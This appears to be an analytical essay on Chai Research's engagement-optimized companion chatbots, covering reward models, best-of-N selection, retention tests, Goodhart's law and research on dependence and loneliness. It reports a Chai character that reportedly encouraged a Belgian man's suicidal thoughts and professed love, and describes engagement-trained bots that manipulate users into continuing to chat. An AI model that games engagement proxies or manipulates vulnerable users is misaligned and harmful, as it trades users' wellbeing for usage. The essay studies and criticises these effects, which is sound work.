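# Chai Research's engagement optimization as a case study in misspecified objectives

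## What did Chai train its chatbots to do, and how?

Chai Research, which usually calls itself Chai AI, is a company in Palo Alto, California, that runs Chai, a smartphone app for chatting with AI characters. Users text with a character that someone else has made, such as a friend, a romantic partner, a film hero or a playground bully, or write their own. Such products are called companion chatbots because companies sell them as a friend, partner or character for a continuing relationship. In May 2026, the company listed the app in Apple's App Store with an 18+ age rating. It was free to download, with monthly subscriptions at $13.99 and $29.99.

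William Beauchamp began building Chai with his sister in Cambridge, England, in 2020, while running an algorithmic trading firm. In a July 2026 press release, the company claimed more than $100 million a year in revenue, "millions" of daily users and a staff of about 15 (Chai AI, 2026). The app was then going through Apple's review process, and Beauchamp called the new version the safest so far. Chai AI's earlier funding announcement, *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT*, reported 2 million daily users in 2025, up from 800,000 at the start of 2024, and an average session of 90 minutes, up from 60.

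Chai Research is not CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Our Research*, the Berkeley group objects to building AI on the principle of "maximizing some proxy for value" and gives clicks as its first example.

An objective is the quantity that a system's builders train or program it to increase. A proxy is a measurable quantity that they use in place of what they care about. A misspecified objective is a goal that differs from what the designers or users want, so a system can do harm by pursuing it well. Chai's objective was engagement, meaning how much people use a product, including how many messages they send, how long they stay, and whether they return. Whether engagement is a misspecified objective depends on what it leaves out, what exactly Chai measured, and how strongly its system optimized for that measurement.

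### The therapist bot

Chai began as a platform where programmers could publish small text bots, and at first hardly anyone wanted them. Beauchamp described this period in January 2025 on the Latent Space podcast, in the episode *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. Beauchamp wrote bots for news, recipes, jokes and quizzes. Then Beauchamp's sister, who wanted to learn Python, wrote a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it, and Beauchamp found that they had been talking to the therapist bot.

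Beauchamp concluded that people could get information more easily without a chatbot, but wanted somebody to talk to who answered immediately, even at three in the morning, and did not judge them. Chai then gave its users simple tools to make their own characters by writing a prompt and choosing a picture and a name.

Twenty people is a tiny sample, and the anecdote comes from a founder explaining a success years later. Still, it shows what Chai counted as evidence from the beginning. In the story, Chai treated the 20 minutes as proof enough, and nobody asked the users whether the therapist had helped them.

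### From user behavior to a reward

In March 2023 Chai published a method for getting users to spend more time chatting. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) write that the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot is its "level of engagement and entertainment". They base their measurements on what they call a simple assumption, that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. They did not ask users whether the longer conversations were better.

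Their main short-term measure is mean conversation length, or MCL, the average number of user messages per chat session. For a set D of sessions, where |C| is the number of user messages in session C and |D| the number of sessions,

MCL(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|, summed over every session C in D.

A simple average of conversation length was awkward to use because a few very long chats would dominate it. On one day in October 2022 the app hosted 531,044 conversations. Half ran to ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. Irvine and colleagues describe the long tail with a power law of slope −1.8, and a true power law with that slope has no finite mean. They therefore redefined MCL to cover only conversations of at most 100 messages. As a result, a chat that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out of the measure, and MCL does not capture the heaviest use.

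The researchers would have preferred to measure day-30 retention, the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. But that takes a month and ties up a group of users throughout. They therefore used mean conversation length (MCL) as a proxy for retention, which was itself a proxy for enjoyment.

The system has three parts. Chai started with GPT-J 6B, an open language model with six billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on novels and other literature, because the team had found that ordinary conversational data made the bot bland.

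Chai then trained a reward model, a second, smaller model that scores candidate replies by how likely they are to keep the user engaged. To get the labeled examples that a reward model needs, OpenAI had paid people to rank replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Irvine and colleagues thought this was slow and expensive, and doubted that annotators could judge engagement well. They instead used pseudo-labels, which are training labels inferred from what users did. They tried several definitions of an engaging reply: one required that the user kept talking after it, another that the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply, and a third that the user gave it enough stars when the app asked for a rating. Their dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot.

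The label for continued conversation depends on a number K, which sets how many more messages the user must send for a reply to count as engaging. Take a chat of six turns, each a user message followed by a reply, with K = 2. After reply 4 the user sent two more messages, so reply 4 gets the label "engaging", and so do replies 1 to 3. After reply 5 the user sent only one more message, and after reply 6 none, so both get the label "not engaging". (The formula as printed gives reply 5 both labels at once, but the definition of K in the text settles the matter.)

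These labels are crude because they treat a user who found the bot dull the same as one who left because their bus arrived. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day at the time, and if a conversation ended at that limit, its last two replies would still be marked as failures. With millions of examples, much of this noise should average out. The resulting model predicts which replies tend to come before more messages, whatever the users' reasons for sending them.

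When a user writes, the fine-tuned chatbot generates N different replies, the reward model R scores each in the light of the conversation so far, and the app sends the winner:

r = argmax R(rʲ), over the candidates r¹, …, rᴺ.

Engineers call this best-of-N selection, or rejection sampling. Chai used N = 4 in most of its tests. At each turn, the system picks whichever of four replies seems most likely to be followed by another message from the user, without planning the conversation.

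### What the tests found

Irvine and colleagues evaluated the reward models with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. One group talked to the chatbot without a reward model and another to the same chatbot with a reward model choosing its replies. To measure MCL, they followed new and existing users for twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. If a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group and thirty days of records. They report only differences from the group without a reward model because the app's audience kept changing.

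| What the reward model learned to predict | Training examples | Change in MCL |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | 12 million | +50.9% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | 12 million | +20.6% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | 1.5 million | +8.6% |
| A rating of three stars or more | not stated | +9.8% |
| A rating of four stars | not stated | +1.2% |

The continuation label increased conversation length the most, which is unsurprising because it was the label closest to that measure, as Irvine and colleagues note. In a thirty-day test of retention, however, the retry label did better than the continuation label. Star ratings, the closest the study came to asking users what they thought, had the least effect on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

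Each tenfold increase in training examples, over a range from 62,000 to 24 million, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in MCL, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5. Generating eight candidate replies instead of four raised MCL by a further 6.9%, and generating sixteen raised it by 13.6%. But each extra candidate takes computing time, and MCL fell by 3% when the team added an artificial delay of one second, so they stayed with four.

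The exact percentages are uncertain. The same small reward model, on the same chatbot, raised MCL by 28% in one test and by 37% in another, a gap well outside the error margins reported for either test. The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to 70%", but the largest figure in its tables is about 51%.

The paper is also visibly unfinished. It gives one improvement as "X%" and one error margin as "±X%", and a drafting note ("can add a line here discussing hypothesis why") remains in the results. These gaps don't cast doubt on the main finding, because the gains are large, recur across many separate tests, and carried over to a second chatbot, Pygmalion, which other developers had fine-tuned from GPT-J. But the paper supports only a rough estimate of the gain, some tens of percent, rather than a figure to two decimal places.

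### How hard best-of-N pushes

Selection doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so turning off the reward model restores the original chatbot. Selection can make some replies more common and others rarer, but choosing among four candidates can make a reply at most four times as likely, and it can't produce a reply that the chatbot would never have written.

A standard way to express this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the replies that the new system sends, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the new system is than the old one to send them. The unit is the nat, and zero means no change. For best-of-N the calculation is short. Give each reply a rank u between 0 and 1, the probability that a random reply from the chatbot would score lower. For a single random reply, u is spread evenly over that range. For the best of N replies its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹,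 which piles up near 1. The divergence is then

∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · ln(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = ln N − (N−1)/N.

Tied scores can only lower the result, so this is an upper bound. It is about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly changes the weights toward higher reward, has no such built-in bound, and its users normally have to add a penalty to keep the model from drifting.

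Best-of-four is mild optimization for any single reply, but the app makes a fresh selection at every turn. Over thirty replies, the ceiling on divergence adds up to about 19 nats, so the whole conversation can become one that the chatbot would seldom have produced without selection. Even so, it took strikingly little optimization to lengthen conversations by a quarter to a half, since the app was only picking the best of four replies from a rather weak model.

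### Blending, Chaiverse and reinforcement learning

Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), kept the reward model but combined three chatbots of 6 to 13 billion parameters, each with reward-model selection. At every turn, one of the three, chosen at random, writes the reply. Each chatbot reads the whole conversation so far, including what the others wrote, so their styles mix. In a thirty-day A/B test, the blend beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computation. (The text gives at least 10,000 users per group, but a figure caption gives 5,000.) The comparison is not quite fair, because the paper describes reward-model selection for the small models and not for GPT-3.5. The blend also had higher engagement than any of its three chatbots alone, which is better evidence for blending.

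Lu and colleagues concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". To get closer to those metrics, they also measure the time each user spends on the app.

Thirty-day tests were still slow, so Chai built Chaiverse, a platform where outside developers can submit language models. Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai hosts each submitted model and shows users pairs of replies from different models, and users pick the reply they prefer. He said that after about 5,000 replies the model has a reliable Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses as in chess. By his account, this cut the wait for a result from thirty days to about three hours, and a team of some five researchers went from testing perhaps three models a week to at least a hundred.

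The speed comes from using a different proxy. A person's choice between two replies shows which one they like at that moment. This is arguably closer to a judgment than whether they send another message, but it doesn't show whether they are glad to have the app a month later. Beauchamp knows that crude tricks can raise such scores, and said that any language model could be made "20% funnier" just by training it to swear. Beauchamp's remedy was to collect more human feedback, make it more robust, and test separately for particular problems such as safety.

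In the same interview, Beauchamp said that Chai now generated 16 candidates for each message, which raises the ceiling from 0.64 nats to 1.84. The reward model needs complete replies to choose from, so the app shows each reply all at once, whereas ChatGPT shows its replies word by word. Beauchamp said the simplest version of the reward model still predicts whether the user will respond.

Since then the company has described its training mostly in press releases, which give little detail and no error margins. In May 2025 Chai AI announced a move from blending to its own 32-billion-parameter model, trained for social interaction. It still used some blending, since that year's funding announcement credits a blend of ten 24-billion-parameter models with over 60% more engagement than OpenAI's GPT-4o. In June 2025 Chai AI (2025) listed best-of-N alongside several methods that, unlike best-of-N,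 change a chatbot's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to the same message and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. According to the release, these methods produce "more engaging conversations and longer Day-30 retention".

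Chai is no longer unusual in judging its chatbots by engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, also treats increased engagement in A/B tests as the primary sign of success, measuring both how many people use the bots and how much they use them.

Chai's news page, *AI Post Training*, reports that by November 2026 the company had increased computing power tenfold for "sustained RL", or prolonged reinforcement learning. The training uses GRPO and two related algorithms. The base model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J. Chai reports continuous improvement and no plateau. The summary does not specify the reward, so it is unclear whether the system still maximizes the chance of another message. If it does, the optimization is no longer limited to choosing the best of four candidate replies, as it was in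 2023.

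## In what sense is engagement a misspecified objective?

Chai's reward model predicted whether a user would send another message. The case for optimizing that prediction assumes that users who answer each reply have long conversations, that users who have long conversations come back, and that users who come back bring in money. Whether the objective is misspecified depends mostly on a further assumption, that these users are also better off, which Irvine and colleagues did not test.

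Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. Irvine and colleagues assume that captivated users are "likely to converse with the system for longer." This is plausible, but the reward model depends on the reverse inference, that users who converse for longer are captivated. People also keep typing because they are correcting a bot that has forgotten their name, or because they can't sleep. Before optimization, these other causes only add noise to the measure, but a system that selects for long chats selects for them along with captivation.

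The damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how closely it correlates with the target. Suppose each candidate reply has a score from the reward model and a value to the user, both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The best of four random draws lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so sending the reply with the highest score changes the value to the user by an average of 1.03ρ standard deviations. The user gains about half a standard deviation if ρ = 0.5, gains nothing if ρ = 0, and gets worse replies if ρ is negative. An imperfect proxy can therefore still benefit users, and Goodhart's law alone does not establish harm. But ρ could be positive for most users and negative for someone in despair, whose longest conversations may be the most harmful ones, and an average over all sessions would hide that harm.

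### Where the chain could break

The first link, from one more message to a better conversation, can easily fail. Most people feel that they should answer a question, so a chatbot can get more replies by always asking one. MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a 2025 podcast episode that Chai sponsored to recruit engineers, covers how an AI trained to maximize engagement can start ending every message with a question. The continuation label also counts a chatbot's message as a success when the user replies to complain that it made no sense.

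The next link, from long conversations to returning users, was weak when Chai tested it. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with the chatbot alone in a thirty-day test. The table gives the change each model produced.

| What the reward model learned to predict | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
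| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper gives no absolute rates. If, for example, 100 of every 1,000 new users would have stayed anyway, a 30.3% gain means about 130 stayed.

Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations more than six times as much as rewarding replies that users did not retry, but raised retention only half as much. The error margins on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the 12.6-point gap is about twice its combined error (√(4.4² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.3). This is decent evidence from a single experiment, but far from conclusive. Rewarding both raised retention by a further 5.6 points, which could be noise.

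All three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount, which is odd because the one trained on retries should have reduced them the most. Fewer retries therefore can't explain why that model's users came back more often, and neither can longer chats, so both short-term measures missed whatever brought them back.

Chai normally ran retention tests only on reward models that had set a new best for conversation length. A team that applied this rule strictly would have rejected the retry model, with its 3.6% gain, and never learned that it was about twice as good at bringing people back.

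So the two measures of engagement diverged under fairly light optimization. The experiment provides no evidence about users' welfare, because both measures record only how much people use the app. A person who returns on the thirtieth day because the chats cheer them up counts the same as one who returns because they can't stop. Someone who was lonely in week one, made friends in week three and deleted the app counts as a loss.

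Returning users don't always bring in income, since a user who never subscribes still adds to computing costs. But the link between returning users and income seems to have held for Chai as a whole. On its website, Chai reports that its first in-house model raised engagement by 10% in February 2023, and shows revenue reaching $70 million a year in 2026. Many things besides engagement could have driven that growth.

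The remaining step is from a paying user to a user who is better off, and the evidence on it is about companion chatbots in general. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, sums up the research for a wellness app. In experiments, a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults, heavier use predicted more loneliness later, but lonelier people also turned to chatbots more, so it is hard to say how much of the loneliness the chatbots caused. If both findings hold, a user could feel better after each chat and still be worse off after a year of them, and neither conversation length nor retention would measure that harm.

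### The Belgian case

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, a health researcher with two young children, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on Chai. Fears about climate change had come to dominate his life. His widow told the newspaper that he would still be alive without those conversations. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) reports that she described his earlier state as worrying, but not so grave that she expected suicide. La Libre read the chat logs and reported that the chatbot had fed his fears, professed love and jealousy, and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

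Some people blamed EleutherAI, which had built Chai's base model, GPT-J. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan rejected this, telling the magazine Vice that all the optimization toward being "more emotional, fun and engaging" was the result of Chai's own efforts (*He Would Still Be Here*, 2023). Beauchamp said the company had worked around the clock to add a crisis notice beneath any discussion that might be unsafe. Vice then tried the app and could still get harmful answers about suicide by asking for them explicitly.

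Rialan's statement establishes who did the optimizing, but not whether the optimizing changed what Eliza wrote to this man. Neither news report establishes whether a reward model had picked the replies he received.

Chai and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also disagree about how well Chai's later safeguards worked. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that from July to September 2025 Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai answered, in the same document, that a separate model took over such messages and offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety ran no technical tests, so the disagreement is unresolved.

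### Rival explanations

Within days of the first reports, people who follow AI risk were discussing the death online and offering different explanations. One commenter wrote that Chai optimizes chatbots for engagement and that such harm was entirely predictable from a company with those values. Another thought that the ordinary safety training OpenAI gives ChatGPT would have been enough, and that Chai had released a model without it. A third wondered whether the model was too unreliable, which would make the death a failure of ability rather than aims. These were brief remarks about Chai specifically, and nobody backed them with data.

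The proponent of the engagement explanation left out a necessary step. A user's death ends the conversation, so a reward for further messages does not favor causing it. The reward could still favor replies that agree with the user, share the user's fears and profess attachment, because such replies keep people talking, and they can be dangerous for a suicidal person. This is a reasonable guess, but Irvine and colleagues did not examine which kinds of reply their reward model scored highly.

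Best-of-four selection only chooses among replies the chatbot has already written, so it could at most have amplified an existing tendency. Some version of the other two explanations has to account for that tendency.

Chai's own study from that spring, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), compared five versions of its chatbot by thirty-day retention and a safety score. Chai users can edit a reply to show what they would have preferred. The researchers trained one version on all of these edits and another on the edits left after removing unsafe ones. Compared with the original chatbot, training on all the edits raised retention by 27.6%, and training on the filtered edits raised it by 20.6%. When the researchers also blocked unsafe replies from the version trained on all the edits, its gain rose to 34.5%.

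The paper gives no error margins, and the unfiltered version was trained on more examples, so the smaller differences may mean little. Still, the last result counts against the idea that engagement and safety always conflict, since Chai could apparently have had more of both.

Lu and colleagues' use of the result is more troubling. They call a safety score between 62.2% and 70.2% optimal because retention peaks there, so they are using engagement to decide how much safety is enough. The score comes from a program that detects toxic language. A tender message that goes along with a despairing user's plans might pass easily because it contains no insults.

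Chai's next safety measure was also a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to conversation length. In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) measured the share of all words in users' conversations that appear on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. But the share rises when a user writes about suicide to ask for help, and falls when the chatbot changes the subject.

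Researchers could test these explanations by scripting conversations with users in distress and running them through the same chatbot with the reward model switched off, then with four candidate replies, then with sixteen. If harmful replies became more common as the number of candidates grew, the engagement reward would be at fault. If safety training removed the harmful replies while the reward stayed the same, the lack of safety training would be the better explanation. If the chatbot were simply unreliable, it would make mistakes in every direction, including cold and irrelevant replies that drive people away, and a more capable model without engagement or safety training would make fewer of them.

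One death can't show which of the three conditions was responsible, because all three may have held at once and nobody can rerun the six weeks with one of them changed. Chai told Vice that the app had 5 million users. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide in any year, so even showing that the app raises the risk would require comparing suicide rates. The logs are good evidence of how the chatbot behaved but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Missing safety training seems the most likely immediate cause of that behavior, since fine-tuning on novels would do little to make a model treat a suicidal user differently from a tragic character. The engagement objective may still have made the problem worse, and it gave Chai no signal that the problem existed.

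### Whose objective?

Another argument, which applies to consumer AI in general, is that a system can be aligned with its operator, the company that runs it, but misaligned with its user. If a company wants higher retention and its model achieves this by wearing down users' reasons to leave, the model is meeting the company's objective. It has no hidden goal and deceives nobody at the company. An engineer who checked only whether the system pursues its assigned objective would find nothing wrong.

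For the company's purposes, conversation length was a flawed objective, as Chai's own thirty-day test showed, but retention may have been close to correct, because Chai earns money from people who keep using the app. If Chai wanted only income, "misspecified" would be the wrong word for its objective, and the complaint would be that the company's interests conflict with its users' interests. A better reward model would then serve the company better without resolving that conflict.

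Chai says that it wants more than income. In its July 2026 press release, Chai AI says its safety system is meant to delight customers and to protect their "long-term wellbeing" and that of the community. If Chai means this, it now has a goal that neither conversation length nor retention measures, and a reward for engagement alone is misspecified by its own standard. Chai has changed the reward somewhat, telling eSafety that in 2025 it used a "Family Friendly Score" during fine-tuning to penalize toxic output. That penalty applies to what the chatbot says, and would not measure whether a user is sleeping less or seeing fewer friends.

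### Continued use as evidence of value

Chai's defenders can answer that adults are the best judges of their own lives, and that people who come back every day for months, and pay, show that they get something from it. Beauchamp comes close to this argument on Latent Space, saying that too much time on Instagram leaves people feeling sad and lonely, but that they can talk to an AI for as long as they like and feel that they have a friend. In MLST's sponsored episode, Beauchamp compares AI companionship to children playing with dolls and argues that shutting down difficult conversations does more harm than allowing them within limits.

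This reply deserves weight. People don't usually fault a novel because readers stay up to finish it, and a critic's idea of what is good for a lonely user is also a proxy, possibly a worse one than the user's own choice. For someone who chats for twenty minutes and then goes to bed, continued use is probably decent evidence of value.

Continued use is weaker evidence of value for the heaviest users, who may find it hard to stop, and economists have formal models of people who choose against their own interests. Treating continued use as evidence of value also assumes that the users are adults. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 1% had used Chai, and the regulator found no robust age checks on the app in the period it examined. Chai also optimizes for continued use, so a high return rate became weaker evidence of value once the company began selecting replies to raise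 it.

Chai could easily test the defense, since it already assigns 10,000 or more new users to each version of its chatbot. After a month, it could ask them, including those who had left, how they were sleeping, how lonely they felt and whether they were glad to have used the app. Even if only one in ten answered, the standard error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.045 standard deviations (√(2/1,000)), small enough to detect a modest effect, though people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. If users assigned the more engaging chatbot also reported better lives, Beauchamp's case would be much stronger.

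## How close is the parallel with recommender systems and "addictive" apps?

A recommender system ranks items, such as posts or videos, by how it predicts each user will respond. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply or stay on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Chai's reward model ranks four possible replies in much the same way, but the user sees only the top one.

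Chai's staff draw the comparison themselves. In a post on the company's blog, *Crowdsourcing the leap to Ten Trillion-Parameter AGI*, Lu (2024) calls a planned controller that would pick a language model for each conversation "equivalent to a recommender system". The controller would score the conversation and each model on a few qualities, such as creativity or factual accuracy, and choose the model that fitted best. Lu lists retries, star ratings and conversation length as possible targets. Chai had already used these signals for its reward models, and Lu leaves open whether they are enough. Beauchamp later told Latent Space that predicting the best model for each request was expensive and gained little, and that mixing models at random got most of the benefit.

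The parallel weakens once the content reaches the user. A feed selects from posts that people have already written for a general audience, while a chatbot writes each message in reply to the user's last one. If a user says they should go to bed, a companion chatbot can ask them to stay, which a TikTok video can't do. It can also speak as a character with feelings, which makes leaving seem unkind in a way that closing a feed does not. Beauchamp noticed early on that users loved compliments from the AI, and remarked that compliments are much easier to get from it than from a human.

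In other respects, Chai's selection is weaker than a feed's. A feed can search millions of posts, while Chai's app chooses among four or sixteen candidates. Feeds also adapt to each person. Beauchamp said that YouTube shows him and his sister completely different videos, but that Chai does well by optimizing for all its users together because they mostly find the same things funny.

Beauchamp thinks the most important difference favors chatbots. He said that after forty minutes of swiping through TikTok he feels he has achieved nothing, whereas people who chat are taking part and so have no "sense of remorse". He put the average TikTok session at 70 minutes, against Chai's 90. If he is right about remorse, Chai's 90 minutes are much better evidence of value than TikTok's 70. But he was relying on what users had told the company, and other accounts are mixed. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025)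 includes accounts from users who credit chatbots with easing depression and loneliness, and one from a user who calls them "an unhealthy coping mechanism" and describes spending hours on them.

### How people can use more of what they value less

Regret matters here because it suggests that people did something they didn't, on reflection, want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it even though the guest hopes somebody will take it away. A guest who had finished the salad would probably be glad of more, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

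Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. They had posts and videos in mind, but a chatbot's reply can stand in for one. The model then needs four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value to system 2 of a reply that it still wants.
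- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each reply, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that a reply appeals to system 1, in which case the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 wants 1/(1−q) replies on average. After that, impulse holds the user for another p/(1−p) replies, which are worth nothing and cost W each. The expected length of a session, T, and its net value to the user, S, are therefore

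T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if S would be negative.

Take two invented chatbots, with v̄ = 3 and W = 1 for both.

| | q | p | Replies the user wants | Further replies on impulse | Session length (T) | Net value (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Chatbot B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

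B beats A by 27% in a test of session length, although the user gets nineteen times as much from A. If the company then made B even more moreish, sessions would keep getting longer until p reached about 0.91, where S falls to zero. Beyond that point the user would quit. The company would lose customers after a series of successful experiments and wouldn't know why.

This problem can arise without greed. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats usage as a record of what they prefer. Chai's continuation label has the same weakness, since it rewards a reply whether the user sent the next message on impulse or after deliberation.

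Day-30 retention should be a better guide, because in the model system 2 decides whether to come back. That fits Chai's finding that the reward model with the longest conversations did not bring the most people back, though many other things could explain it. But a return visit shows only that S is above zero, not whether it is 1 or 19. The model also assumes that each item is independent of the last, which is plainly false of a conversation, and that users can predict how a session will turn out.

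Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but Milli and colleagues found that users wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in a chronological list. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets that the engagement ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked the user about each one. Users' preference for the political tweets was 0.18 standard deviations lower under engagement ranking. Tweets from the engagement ranking also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the political ones were more hostile to the other side, by 0.24.

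Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement was a bad guide to what they wanted in politics and a slightly useful one in general, roughly as one would expect of a proxy weakly correlated with users' preferences. Engagement data is also easy to collect, because every tap produces some, while few users answer surveys. In *What's Right and What's Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022), an article associated with the Berkeley center CHAI, Jonathan Stray, Priyanjana Bengani and Luke Thorburn examine why platforms optimize for engagement despite its known harms, and they expect the practice to last.

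### Heavy use, dependence and loneliness

In everyday speech an app is "addictive" if it is hard to put down, but clinicians use stricter criteria. The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder, for example, requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it before other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year. A 90-minute session does not establish that someone meets these criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that moreishness is not enough for addiction either, because models of addiction also include how past use changes the way a person feels when using again or going without.

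Studies of chatbots mostly use questionnaires to measure something milder than addiction. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures "emotional dependence", which covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and "problematic use", which means compulsive use with bad consequences. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

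This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to chat. OpenAI's Jason Phang, one of the researchers, told Platformer in *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* that he did not want to draw strong conclusions from a preliminary study. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, less than a third of Chai's average session.

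Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, and their results are evidence against equating engaging with harmful. People given a chatbot with an emotionally expressive voice used it for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, but they reported less dependence than text users at the same level of use. The comparison is imperfect because it adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself had changed. The advantage also shrank among heavier users.

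The best evidence on companion-like behavior comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version for four weeks of short weekday conversations. In the first session, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Meanwhile, users grew sadder each week about conversations ending. This sadness rose faster with the warm versions and averaged 6 points higher.

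Psychologists describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that can lead to dependence. Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people chatted only once. Compared with that group, people who chatted for a month showed no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and sadness at a goodbye is far from a clinical disorder. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, and that users' early ratings overstate how much they will enjoy that manner later.

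Another trial points the other way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with a companion every day for three weeks with people who played word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, and the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially in the first two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a follow-up four weeks later, which found the word games more habit-forming than the companion. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation on loneliness, in either direction.

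None of these trials assigned anyone to 90 minutes a day, and none used a chatbot selected for engagement. The randomized evidence gives little reason to expect light use to change loneliness. The evidence on use as heavy as Chai's is correlational, and part of the correlation probably arises because lonely people seek company.

### Would competition favor better companions?

Kaj Sotala's 2023 essay *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* is more hopeful about companion chatbots in general and argues that the market may favor those that are good for their users. Beauchamp believes something similar about Chai. He told Latent Space that "you can't cheat consumers" and that users who get bored can try Character.AI for a day.

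Kleinberg and colleagues' model lends this some support. A company without rivals can push moreishness until its users get almost nothing from the app. But if both chatbots in the example were available, users deciding with system 2 would open A, and B would have to improve or lose its customers. Competition helps only if people can judge beforehand which app will leave them better off. Kirk's results make that doubtful, since the warm versions increased participants' intention to seek AI companionship even as the pleasure faded.

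So far the large companies seem to be competing on engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that 7 of the 8 models Meta deployed between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in how many people used the bots and 19.4% in how much they used them. Each test lasted seven days, too short to detect a decline like the one Kirk and colleagues measured over four weeks. Meta relied less than Chai on predicting whether a user would send another message. It found behavioral data noisy, so its main reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. It used predictions of whether the user would continue within ten minutes only to help choose training examples.

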